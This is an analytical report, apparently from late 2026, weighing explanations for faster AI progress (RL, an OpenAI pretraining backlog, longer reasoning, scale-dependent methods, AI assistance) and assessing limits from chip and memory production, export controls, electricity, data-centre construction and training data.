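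nostalgebraist offers the simplest alternative to AI assistance, which is that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different dates, for the same reason. OpenAI's speed-up came when it introduced large-scale RL for reasoning. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's speed-up could then be the same transition arriving a year later.

The 2024 break is strong evidence that RL can have an effect this large. Lorica attributes to RL much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were almost the same. Companies moved compute into a stage of training they had hardly used, where each extra operation produced a larger gain, so the change did not require total training compute to grow any faster.

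Such a gain fades once RL takes up a large share of the budget. Suppose RL compute starts at 1% of pretraining compute, pretraining compute grows fivefold a year, and the ratio of RL to pretraining compute grows tenfold a year. RL compute then grows 50-fold a year, or 1.7 orders of magnitude, and matches pretraining compute after two years. From then on, it can grow only about as fast as total compute, which is fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. If each order of magnitude adds the same number of points, RL's yearly contribution falls by about 60%.

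*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that growth in time horizons would slow in 2026 or 2027 as RL became a sizeable part of compute spending. Time horizons were then growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. The slowdown hasn't clearly arrived. RL compute had apparently caught up with pretraining compute in Grok 4 as early as July 2025, yet the ECI record kept rising at the same rate for almost another year. Either companies kept finding better ways to do RL, or something else sustained the pace as RL's effect faded.

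Even if progress returned to its old pace, models would keep the gains from the speed-up. At the ECI rates from before and after the 2024 break, 21 months of faster progress adds about 12 extra points, or a year and a half of progress at the old pace.

For Anthropic, the two explanations may each be right about a different period. METR, which saw the company's RL data, thinks factors other than AI mattered more in late 2025, which fits nostalgebraist's account of how the break began. But METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't see why it thinks the cause changed, which weakens the case.

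### A backlog at OpenAI

OpenAI's steep fall in pretraining loss needs another explanation, because RL hardly changes that measure. gw argues that OpenAI's researchers kept finding better methods during the two years when the company failed to scale up pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a base model from around March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. The loss chart bends at almost exactly that date.

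After Spud, OpenAI could scale up quickly because it had built up far more compute than its recent pretraining runs used. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra. The largest pretraining runs usually take three to four months, so that gap leaves time for one or more larger runs. gw calls this backlog of unused compute the null hypothesis, the default explanation unless the evidence favours another, and criticises METR for leaving it out of its analysis of the loss.

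On this account, more training compute helped cause the speed-up, because OpenAI used in a few months the compute it could have used over two years. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 0.76 in the second half of 2026, an average of roughly 0.04 a year. Cotra and Denain put the recent rate at 0.156 a year. If the backlog explains the difference, the fall should slow to about a quarter of its present rate once OpenAI has caught up.

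Anthropic is a partial check because it should have had no comparable backlog. Its models' loss also seems to have fallen somewhat faster in 2026, which a common cause such as AI assistance would explain. The size of OpenAI's break fits the backlog better than a common cause, and the smaller change at Anthropic is probably a better guide to how much pretraining research has sped up.

### Longer and more expensive answers

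Toby Ord argues that much of the progress since 2024 came from letting models use more compute on each answer. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, he separated the direct effect of RL from the effect of longer reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, RL added 9 percentage points and longer reasoning added 15 (63% of the gain). On a practice version of a mathematics competition, RL added 4 points and longer reasoning added 45 (92% of the gain). The 92% figure is less reliable because scores near 0% or 100% don't follow the straight lines he used.

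Ord worries about who will pay for longer reasoning, since its cost recurs with every answer. If each new level of ability needs ten or a hundred times as much inference, measured progress will outpace what anyone can afford to use.

One reply to Ord's objection is to compare an agent's cost with that of a person doing the same work. Suppose an agent's bill rises from 50 cents for a five-minute task to $50 for an eight-hour one. A person paid $100 an hour would cost about $8 for the first task and $800 for the second, so the agent costs about 6% as much in both cases. Rising costs per task are therefore compatible with steady economic progress, as long as they rise no faster than the value of the task. Ord's objection is strongest for companies that must answer huge numbers of questions at a low cost each, where even a tenfold increase may be too much.

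Longer answers help explain the speed-up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but they can't explain the 2026 break in OpenAI's loss. On the test that measures loss, a model makes each prediction without reasoning first, so more inference compute can't improve its result, and the improvement must have come from training.

The cost of inference may also limit how far AI can speed up research. dprkay estimates from an OpenAI chart that daily spending on AI for a researcher at the company's 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to $7,500. Even if the true cost is a tenth of that, it can double only a few more times before it becomes unsustainable. Cheaper models would help, though dprkay thinks they might delay the limit by only a few months.

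### Better methods that depend on compute

In most of these explanations, better methods caused at least part of the speed-up. To measure algorithmic progress, researchers usually ask how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated this from more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. It added time to a scaling law, so that a newer model counted as having more parameters or data than it really had. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. It also found that growth in compute contributed even more to performance than better methods did.

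Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the source of those gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The earlier work implied a 22,000-fold improvement in efficiency over the period. They removed important innovations one at a time from small models and could account for less than a factor of 10. Other innovations from the literature added less than another factor of 10. Most of the rest came from the switch from older networks called LSTMs to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. Allowing for this, they could explain a gain of about 6,900-fold.

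A small difference in exponents is enough to produce this effect. Suppose the reducible loss of an old method falls as C^(−0.10) and that of a new method as C^(−0.11), where C is training compute, and the two perform equally at some small amount C₀. To match the new method at C, the old one needs C₀ × (C/C₀)^1.1. The new method's advantage is therefore

(C/C₀)^0.1,

which is 1.3 times at 10C₀, 3.2 times at 100,000C₀ and 10 times at 10¹⁰C₀. Nobody has to invent anything for the measured advantage to grow. A company only has to train larger models.

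Work from 2026 also finds modest gains at small scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined training recipes published between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same years and trained models on each combination. Their largest runs used about one fifty-millionth of the compute of Grok 4. They compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different data are not comparable. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better models by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44 times in six years, whereas a halving of the compute needed every eight months would give about 500. The gap would fit with many improvements working best at scale, but private methods could also be better than the public ones they tested.

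In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks this matters less for measurements that AI companies make themselves, because they probably compare new methods with methods only a few months old, at nearly the same scale. In the example above, three months of growth at a fivefold annual rate multiplies compute by 1.5 and raises the new method's advantage by only 4%, whereas over a decade the effect is very large. The companies have not published data that would show which kind of comparison they make, and Davidson asks them to do so.

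Compute therefore contributed more to past progress than a simple split between chips and methods implies, but this doesn't make it a better explanation of the *speed-up*. If compute grows at a steady rate, so does the advantage in the formula. Scale-dependent methods could produce a break in the trend only if compute growth sped up, or if a new method with a better exponent arrived, as the transformer once did.

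### Which explanations predict further acceleration

Of the possible explanations, only AI assistance would make progress keep getting faster, and only if that assistance improves faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find. Under the other explanations, the faster pace would last for a while or fade.

| Explanation | Change it explains best | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistance | Anthropic in 2026 | The rate rises further as the assistants improve |
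| More compute for experiments | Anthropic in 2026 | The faster pace lasts while this budget grows faster than it used to |
| One unusually large model | The jump at Mythos | The old rate returns from a higher level |
| Large-scale RL | The industry in 2024, perhaps Anthropic in late 2025 | The rate falls as RL reaches a large share of compute |
| Pretraining backlog | OpenAI's loss in 2026 | Loss falls more slowly once OpenAI catches up |
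| Longer answers | The industry in 2024 | Scores rise while users will pay for more inference |

METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted the details. OpenAI's Pachocki expects a burst of discoveries in training methods as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. Neither forecast is conclusive, because both come from people who have seen evidence that others have not.

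The next year's evidence should distinguish between the explanations better than last year's did, because a company can introduce large-scale RL or clear a backlog only once. If Anthropic's rate doubles again while its training compute grows as before, nostalgebraist's explanation will account for little of the increase. If the rate falls back even though its researchers use ever better assistants, METR's 80% was probably too high.

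## Can chip and memory production keep pace?

Chip production is growing more slowly than the largest training runs have, but it may not need to keep pace for several years. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5× a year, half the rate of the largest runs. A single run still uses a small share of the world's chips, so runs can keep growing faster than the chip supply until that share becomes large. However, both chips and the memory that goes into them were already scarce in 2026.

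### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips and send nearly all of their designs to TSMC in Taiwan for manufacturing, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. TSMC prints circuits onto silicon wafers and cuts them into logic dies, the parts that do the arithmetic. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feeds data to the dies. TSMC then joins dies and memory into a finished chip, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before it ships. Chip output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps.

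The most advanced circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. ASML (2026) put its capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65 in 2026. It planned to add 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 110. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* that by October, ASML had concluded that even this would not fully meet demand. The company is also selling more upgrades for machines its customers already own. According to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster as AI demand outstrips*, it is cutting the time to build a machine from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16.

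A new chip plant, or fab, takes much longer to build, at two to four years and sometimes more, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank. Chipmakers name each generation of their process in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer ones. TSMC's 3 nm lines, which make the newest Nvidia and Google chips, ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025. Since late 2025 they have run near or above 100%, partly because TSMC has delayed maintenance. Customers have booked its 2 nm capacity through 2028.

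TSMC plans to build 13 plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad, for advanced chips and packaging, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a report on its October 2026 earnings call. A second plant in Arizona should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and an additional 3 nm plant in Taiwan in the first half of 2028. TSMC also expects to double its 2 nm output in 2027, according to 郑's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026). In April, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027. By October, he could no longer tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded.

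Packaging capacity has grown faster than wafer production. Epoch AI cites industry estimates that TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. These estimates imply growth of about 2.6× in 2024 and 1.9× in 2025. CNAS quotes a description of packaging in 2026 as "tight but easing", although a packaging shortage reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast for Google's 2026 chips from four million to three million.

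### How far AI can take wafers from other products

AI chip output can grow faster than wafer output because AI companies can outbid other buyers, and because each new generation gets more computing power out of a wafer:

AI computing power sold = advanced wafers × share used for AI × computing power per wafer

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. If wafer output then grows 1.3× a year and computing power per wafer keeps pace with Moore's law, at 1.41× a year, the computing power of AI chips produced can grow 1.83× a year without AI taking a larger share of wafers. For it to grow 2.5× a year, AI's share would have to rise by a factor of 1.36 each year, going from 12% to 100% in nearly seven years. If it had to grow 5× a year, like the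 largest training runs, AI would use every advanced wafer in just over two years.

Some production lines reach their limit sooner. The 12% covers 3 nm to 5 nm wafers, but the newest AI chips need 3 nm, the process in shortest supply. Outbidding phone makers has also become harder, because TSMC reserves some capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, to protect itself in case demand for AI falls.

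### The memory shortage

HBM consists of stacked memory dies, which let a chip read far more data per second than it could from ordinary memory. The dies are a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, so AI chips compete with those products for the same factories. HBM also needs more wafers per gigabyte, so a manufacturer that switches wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM loses three to four gigabytes of DRAM for every gigabyte of HBM it gains.

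Some DRAM prices rose more than 600% in 2025. Memory manufacturers had little spare capacity when demand rose. They lost money on memory in 2023 and cut investment in new plants that year and the next. The industry has often built too much after a shortage, and CNAS notes that such cycles reduced it from over 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three main ones. Improvements in memory density have also stalled over the past decade, so higher output now depends mostly on new plants.

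AI now accounts for most of the demand for DRAM, so the shortage has also hurt makers of phones and computers. In May 2026, CNAS cited analysts who expected the smartphone market to shrink by 13% that year and the PC market by 11%.

If AI already uses more than half of all DRAM, taking the rest would less than double AI's supply and leave none for anything else. After that, memory for AI can grow only as fast as total production. Memory makers are expanding quickly. According to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, ASML expected its sales of machines for memory production to grow 75% in 2026, compared with 25% for advanced logic. Those machines will take time to increase output because the plants that house them take years to build. SK Hynix's chief executive has said the shortage could last until 2030.

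An earlier forecast of a memory limit was too pessimistic. In 2023, Constantin pointed out in *The Transistor Cliff* that arithmetic speed had risen 90,000-fold in 20 years, while the speed of reading ordinary memory had risen only 30-fold. In one of her scenarios, this would limit growth in AI compute to a factor of 3 by 2030. Yet only two years later, Grok 4 used about 25 times as much training compute as GPT-4. Constantin had worried that heat would prevent manufacturers from stacking much more memory, but the total bandwidth of HBM has since grown more than 4× a year. The present shortage comes from limited factory output, so better chip designs can only partly relieve it.

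### Why training runs can outgrow the chip supply

In 2023, the supply of AI computing power grew faster than the largest training runs, with quarterly sales rising about 6×, led by Nvidia's H100. Since 2024, supply has grown more slowly than the largest runs. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and could be a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. Quarterly figures are also uneven. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of Google's TPU chips by its partner Broadcom doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, reaching the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

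Growth rates are lower further back in the chain of production:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs, since 2020 | 5× |
| Capacity of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Computing power per dollar spent on chips, since 2023 | 1.49× |
| TSMC's revenue, 2026 | 1.44× |
| ASML's EUV capacity, planned for 2027 | 1.3× |

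If computing power per dollar grows 1.49× a year and the total computing power sold grows 2.5×, spending on chips must grow about 1.7× a year after inflation. Epoch AI found that computing power per dollar rose unevenly. It was almost flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over most new spending.

These gains haven't always made computing cheaper to rent. CNAS cites two price indexes showing that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more in early 2026 than several years earlier. Better chips would normally have pushed the price down.

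A training run can grow faster than the chip supply by using a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the world's stock of AI chips had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s by about the start of 2026. A run as large as Grok 4's would occupy about 55,000 H100s, or less than 0.4% of that stock, for 8.6 months if the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed. If runs grew 5× a year and the stock grew 2.5×, a run's share would double every year, reaching a tenth of all AI chips in just under five years and all of them in about eight.

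So far the share has needed to rise only about 1.4× a year, because longer runs have supplied the rest of the growth.

No company could devote every chip in the world to one training run. Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so the leading developers have some room to increase their share. Epoch AI points out that once they have used up that room, the whole build-out would have to accelerate for training compute to stay on its trend. Judging by the wafer arithmetic above, that would be hard. Without that acceleration, growth in training compute would fall towards the growth rate of the chip supply.

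### The limited gain from lower precision

Part of the growth in computing power came from using less precise numbers. A 32-bit number can take about four billion values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number 16. Neural networks can work well with fewer bits if developers handle the rounding carefully. Halving the bits per number roughly doubles a chip's speed, because the same circuits and memory can handle about twice as many numbers.

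Shrinking each number from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, for a gain of roughly a factor of 8. Another halving, to 2 bits, would leave only four possible values for each number. Epoch AI judges that most of the easy gains were gone by 2025 and that little or no room remains to go below today's 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

The performance of a single chip has grown about 1.6× a year since 2015, or about 110-fold over ten years. If the change from 32 to 8 bits supplied a factor of 4, other improvements supplied a factor of about 27, or 1.4× a year. By this rough estimate, without further gains from lower precision, the chip supply would grow about 2.2× a year instead of 2.5×, unless manufacturers made up the difference with more chips or better designs.

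Measuring arithmetic speed alone can also understate progress. When a language model writes an answer, the chip must keep reading the model's parameters from memory, and it often sits idle until they arrive. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes an Inference Performance Index that accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic speed. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6×.

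Faster inference also speeds up training, since a model generates huge numbers of answers during reinforcement learning. Pretraining benefits less because it processes many tokens at once and spends more time on arithmetic. The 4.6× rate will be hard to sustain if it depends on putting more memory into each chip while memory is scarce.

### Export controls

US export controls affect who gets the chips more than how many the world makes. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and loosened them later that year. The United States and several allies also restrict exports of EUV machines and HBM, which makes it harder for China to produce its own AI chips.

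Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. Huawei, China's main chip designer, has a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. Smuggling has weakened the export controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. Its estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

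CNAS argues that scarcity has strengthened the case for export controls, because older chips for China use the same wafers, memory and packaging as new chips for American companies. When uncertainty over the rules held up sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved production capacity to its Rubin chips, for which it had confirmed American orders. Supporters of limited sales reply that these sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware. CNAS doubts this because the Chinese government is already spending billions on its own chip industry.

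## Can electricity supply and data-centre construction keep pace?

Electricity will probably delay many data centres and make them more expensive, but it is unlikely to stop the largest training runs from growing before 2030. The world produces far more power than AI uses. The main difficulty is delivering a gigawatt (GW), or a billion watts, to one site by the date the chips arrive, because new power lines usually take longer to build than the data centre.

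### From watts to training compute

An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts. Counting the other processors, the network and the cooling that it needs, Epoch AI puts the total at about 1,700 watts. The chips themselves therefore use only about 40% of a site's electricity, and a 1 GW site could run about 590,000 H100s. The compute available for training is then

(site power / power per chip) × chip speed × utilisation × time.

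A 1 GW site full of H100s could perform 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days if the chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, about what Meta achieved with Llama 3.1.

In the same 100 days, Colossus 2, with its capacity of 1.5 million H100s, could perform

1.5 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP,

or ten times the estimate for Grok 4. The site's owner, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), is unlikely to use it that way, because it rents part of the site to Anthropic.

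A site of that capacity would need about 2.5 GW if it used H100s. The largest sites are only now approaching 1 GW, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. OpenAI's disclosures of its total power capacity show the same improvement. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts these power figures into H100 equivalents (H100e), using assumptions about which chips OpenAI had.

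| End of year | OpenAI's power capacity | Estimated computing capacity | Watts per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 100,000 H100e | 2,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 400,000 H100e | 1,500 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million H100e | 1,100 |

The electrical power for OpenAI's computing grew about 9.5-fold in two years, and its computing capacity grew 17-fold. This capacity is spread over many sites, and OpenAI uses it to serve customers as well as to train models.

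Single sites show a similar gap. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3× a year. The record for computing capacity has grown 3.3× a year, so computing capacity per watt must have grown about 1.4× a year.

If training compute grows 5× a year, while computation per watt and the length of runs each grow 1.4× a year, the power for the largest run must grow about 2.6× a year. Power at the largest site has grown nearly that fast. Once runs stop getting longer, the power needed will grow about 3.6× a year, and a company that wants to stay on the trend will have to combine several sites.

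### How fast companies build

A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Epoch AI measures this from when satellite images or permits show land clearing or construction to when the site's total power passes 1 GW. When it can't see inside a building, it usually assumes that the first chips start working 150 days after the roof is finished. It often estimates power from visible cooling equipment, so a figure could be off by a factor of two, though its estimates were nearly exact in the two cases it could check.

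Build times vary widely around the average. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Smaller sites can go up much faster. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre into use in 122 days.

Epoch AI has identified the sites that have held the record for computing capacity and those due to take it next. The table lists some of them, using Epoch's November figure for Colossus 2.

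| Site | Owner | Date | Capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | September 2024 | 100,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | June 2025 | 300,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | May 2026 | 760,000 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | November 2026 | 1.5 million |
| Goodnight (planned) | Google | October 2027 | 2 million |
| Hyperion (planned) | Meta | January 2028 | 3.7 million |

Growth from 1.5 million to 3.7 million H100e in 14 months is about 2.2× a year, well below the recent 3.3×. Epoch's database covers only 44% of the world's AI compute, so a larger site may be missing from it. But the plans could also slip, because in June 2026 Epoch expected Hyperion to go from no working chips at the start of December to 3.7 million H100e thirteen months later.

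OpenAI plans to grow just as fast. It forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, and to reach 12 GW by the end of that year, its capacity would have to grow 2.5× a year from 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, OpenAI's Stargate programme of US sites had 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026, with more than 9 GW projected by 2029. OpenAI also rents capacity elsewhere, so Stargate doesn't have to supply the whole 12 GW, but most of the capacity the company is counting on was not yet operating.

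### Enough power in the world, too little in some places

The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects in its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* that data centres could use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That is an average draw of about 114 gigawatts. An earlier IEA report, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, put consumption at 485 TWh in 2025 and projected 950 TWh for 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity. These totals cover all data centres, including those not used for AI.

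Data centres cluster, so even three per cent of world demand may be hard to supply locally. The IEA counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 GW, about the peak demand of Great Britain (Morales, 2026, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*). The strain depends heavily on the size of the host country's grid. Epoch AI (2025) calculated that 30 GW is about 5% of the average load on the US grid and 2.5% of China's, but 90% of the UK's.

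In several major markets, announced data centres would draw more power than the whole local system uses at its peak. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), planned projects far exceed what the grid can now support in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland. The IEA does not expect all of them to be built. Developers often apply in several places for a data centre they mean to build only once, so the queue of applications overstates real demand.

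Data centres can outpace electricity supply largely because they take less time to build than grid infrastructure. O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *Data centers and AI*, citing the IEA's outlook, that a data centre takes two or three years, while a high-voltage line or a new substation takes roughly twice as long. For the United States, Epoch's 2024 study estimated about ten years for new transmission lines and an average wait of five years to connect a power plant. More than 2,500 GW of projects are stuck in connection queues worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, though that figure includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries waiting to supply power.

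The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines and transformers as bottlenecks, in addition to grid connections and power lines. It also includes shortages of memory and advanced packaging, which already limit chip output. So a lack of either power or chips can delay a site even when it has the other.

### Gas turbines, batteries and switching off

Many US developers plan to avoid the queue by generating power on site, usually from natural gas. Satellite images show that about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building, according to the IEA. An isolated data centre can't draw on the grid's other power plants when one of its generators fails, so the IEA calculates that developers must install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site demands.

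AI developers can afford the power they need. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt. An H100 chip needs 1.7 kilowatts, so its share of the plant would cost about $1,500, or $2,600 with 70% extra capacity. The chip cost about $30,000. Even with carbon capture and running costs, Epoch found that power would add only about 20% to the cost of the hardware. Epoch expected that figure to reach 40% by 2030, because the price of computing falls faster than its energy use.

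Data-centre developers can raise the money for gas turbines more easily than they can get the turbines. Turbine orders rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA doubts that on-site gas is a faster route to power for the industry as a whole. It expects data centres to have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas capacity by 2030. That would be enough for several very large training sites, but most developers would still have to wait for a grid connection.

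Batteries smooth the rapid swings in power demand that AI training causes. Thousands of chips start and stop work together, and the servers' demand can swing by more than half of its rated maximum within a second. The IEA thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. Most run down after a few hours, so they can carry a site through an evening peak but not through a week of little sun or wind.

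A cheaper option is for data centres to use less power when demand peaks. A grid has to meet the highest demand of the year, so much of its equipment stands idle the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the US grid could find room for 76 GW of data centres if they cut their annual consumption by 0.25% during peaks, the equivalent of shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. Even if all 22 hours fell within a 100-day training run, the run would take less than 1% longer, a small delay compared with getting connected a year or two sooner. Ostrovsky points out that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. The grid operator also has to trust that the load will drop when asked, and most connection rules are based on the assumption that it won't.

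### Training one model at several sites

If no single place can supply enough power, a company can split a training run across several sites. Each site works on its own share of the text and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The sites must combine these changes before the next step, so training depends on how quickly signals travel between them (latency) and how much data the links can carry per second (bandwidth).

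Epoch's 2024 study analysed both limits. Signals in optical fibre travel at two thirds of the speed of light, so a trip round an 11,000-kilometre loop joining the main US data centres takes 55 milliseconds. Each training step needs two trips to combine the corrections, which takes 110 milliseconds, so a 300-day run has time for about 240 million steps. At 60 million tokens per step, the model could train on 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens, enough for a run of about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. That is 100,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4, so distance alone is not an obstacle.

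Bandwidth is the tighter limit. Suppose a model has 16 trillion parameters and each correction takes 8 bits. Combining them means sending about twice that much data:

2 × 16 trillion × 8 bits = 256 trillion bits.

One high-end network switch of the time, carrying 51.2 trillion bits a second, needed 5 seconds for this. At 5 seconds a step, a 300-day training run could use about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A company can lay more fibre and install more switches. Epoch expected links to be 80 to 400 times as fast by 2030, which would allow runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The cost would be small compared with that of the chips.

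Chips in the same building also have to exchange data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (2024), modelled this traffic for a three-month run. On their main assumptions, chips would start to lose much of their useful speed in runs larger than about 10²⁸ FLOP, and runs larger than about 10³¹ FLOP would be infeasible. Processing more text in each step, or building models with fewer layers, would raise both limits. The 100-day run on Colossus 2 would use about half of the lower limit, so developers may soon be able to test those assumptions.

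Ostrovsky expects the largest training runs to need 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue, while the largest US power plant can generate about 7 GW. In October 2025, Epoch AI outlined a 10 GW run spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but judged that developers would probably build single sites of several gigawatts first, which fits the plans for Hyperion. Reinforcement learning should be easier to spread out than pretraining, because a site that only generates answers needs just an occasional updated copy of the model.

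### Local opposition

Residents can block a data centre even when it has funding and electricity. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 US states on 3 November 2026. Voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

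The evidence on whether data centres raise electricity bills is mixed. A 2025 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, which Ostrovsky describes, found that US states where electricity demand grew tended to have lower average retail prices, since more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have many data centres, often had smaller price rises than the country as a whole between 2020 and 2025. But wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% in the year to early 2026, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Some analysts blame the regional grid operator's demand forecasts instead.

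The evidence for the complaint about air pollution is stronger near some sites. Nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods close to Colossus 1 after xAI installed gas turbines there. On-site gas is the industry's quickest way to power a data centre without relying on the grid, but it may become harder to use because it gives neighbours a better reason to object.

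When a town votes against a data centre, the developer usually builds it elsewhere rather than cancelling it. Relocation matters more for a data centre than for a warehouse, because few places have a gigawatt of spare power and the second-choice site may have a longer queue for a grid connection.

### Ceiling, delay or cost

Growth in AI compute could slow substantially if the IEA's electricity projection is right. The agency expects electricity use by AI-focused data centres to triple between 2025 and 2030, or grow about 1.25× a year. If chips also do 1.4× as much computation per watt each year, the world's AI compute would grow about 1.7× a year, compared with roughly 3× in 2025.

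That projection looks low against recent experience. Consumption by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, and the capacity of AI factories more than tripled in 18 months, according to the IEA's satellite tracking. The IEA kept its forecast close to the previous year's because of bottlenecks, some of them in chipmaking. Ostrovsky thinks US power supply will probably keep up because companies willing to pay for the chips will also pay for the electricity. The cost estimates partly support him, but money can't always resolve a planning dispute or shorten a four-year wait for a substation.

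If every new site opens six months late, growth is set back by six months but continues at the same rate. But if each doubling in the largest site's power takes longer than the last, the growth rate falls. Over four years, the largest site's power would grow 28-fold if it doubled every ten months, and only 16-fold if it doubled every twelve.

Power seems more likely to limit growth after 2030 than before. Ostrovsky estimates that US AI data centres could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue, not far below the 120 GW that all of US industry used on average in 2025. In a 2024 study, Epoch judged that going much beyond 100 GW would take an unprecedented effort, however much developers were willing to spend.

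## Will training data run short?

Public text probably won't run short before about 2028. Developers should be able to make it last a few years longer, though researchers have tested most of the methods for doing this only on small models. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead needs tasks whose answers a computer can check, and outsiders know much less about the supply of those.

### How much text a large run needs

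With about 20 tokens per parameter, and 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, a balanced run of C FLOP needs

tokens = √(20 × C / 6).

If compute grows fivefold a year, training therefore needs 2.2 times as much text each year as the year before. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) puts the web's growth at 10% a year at most. It estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

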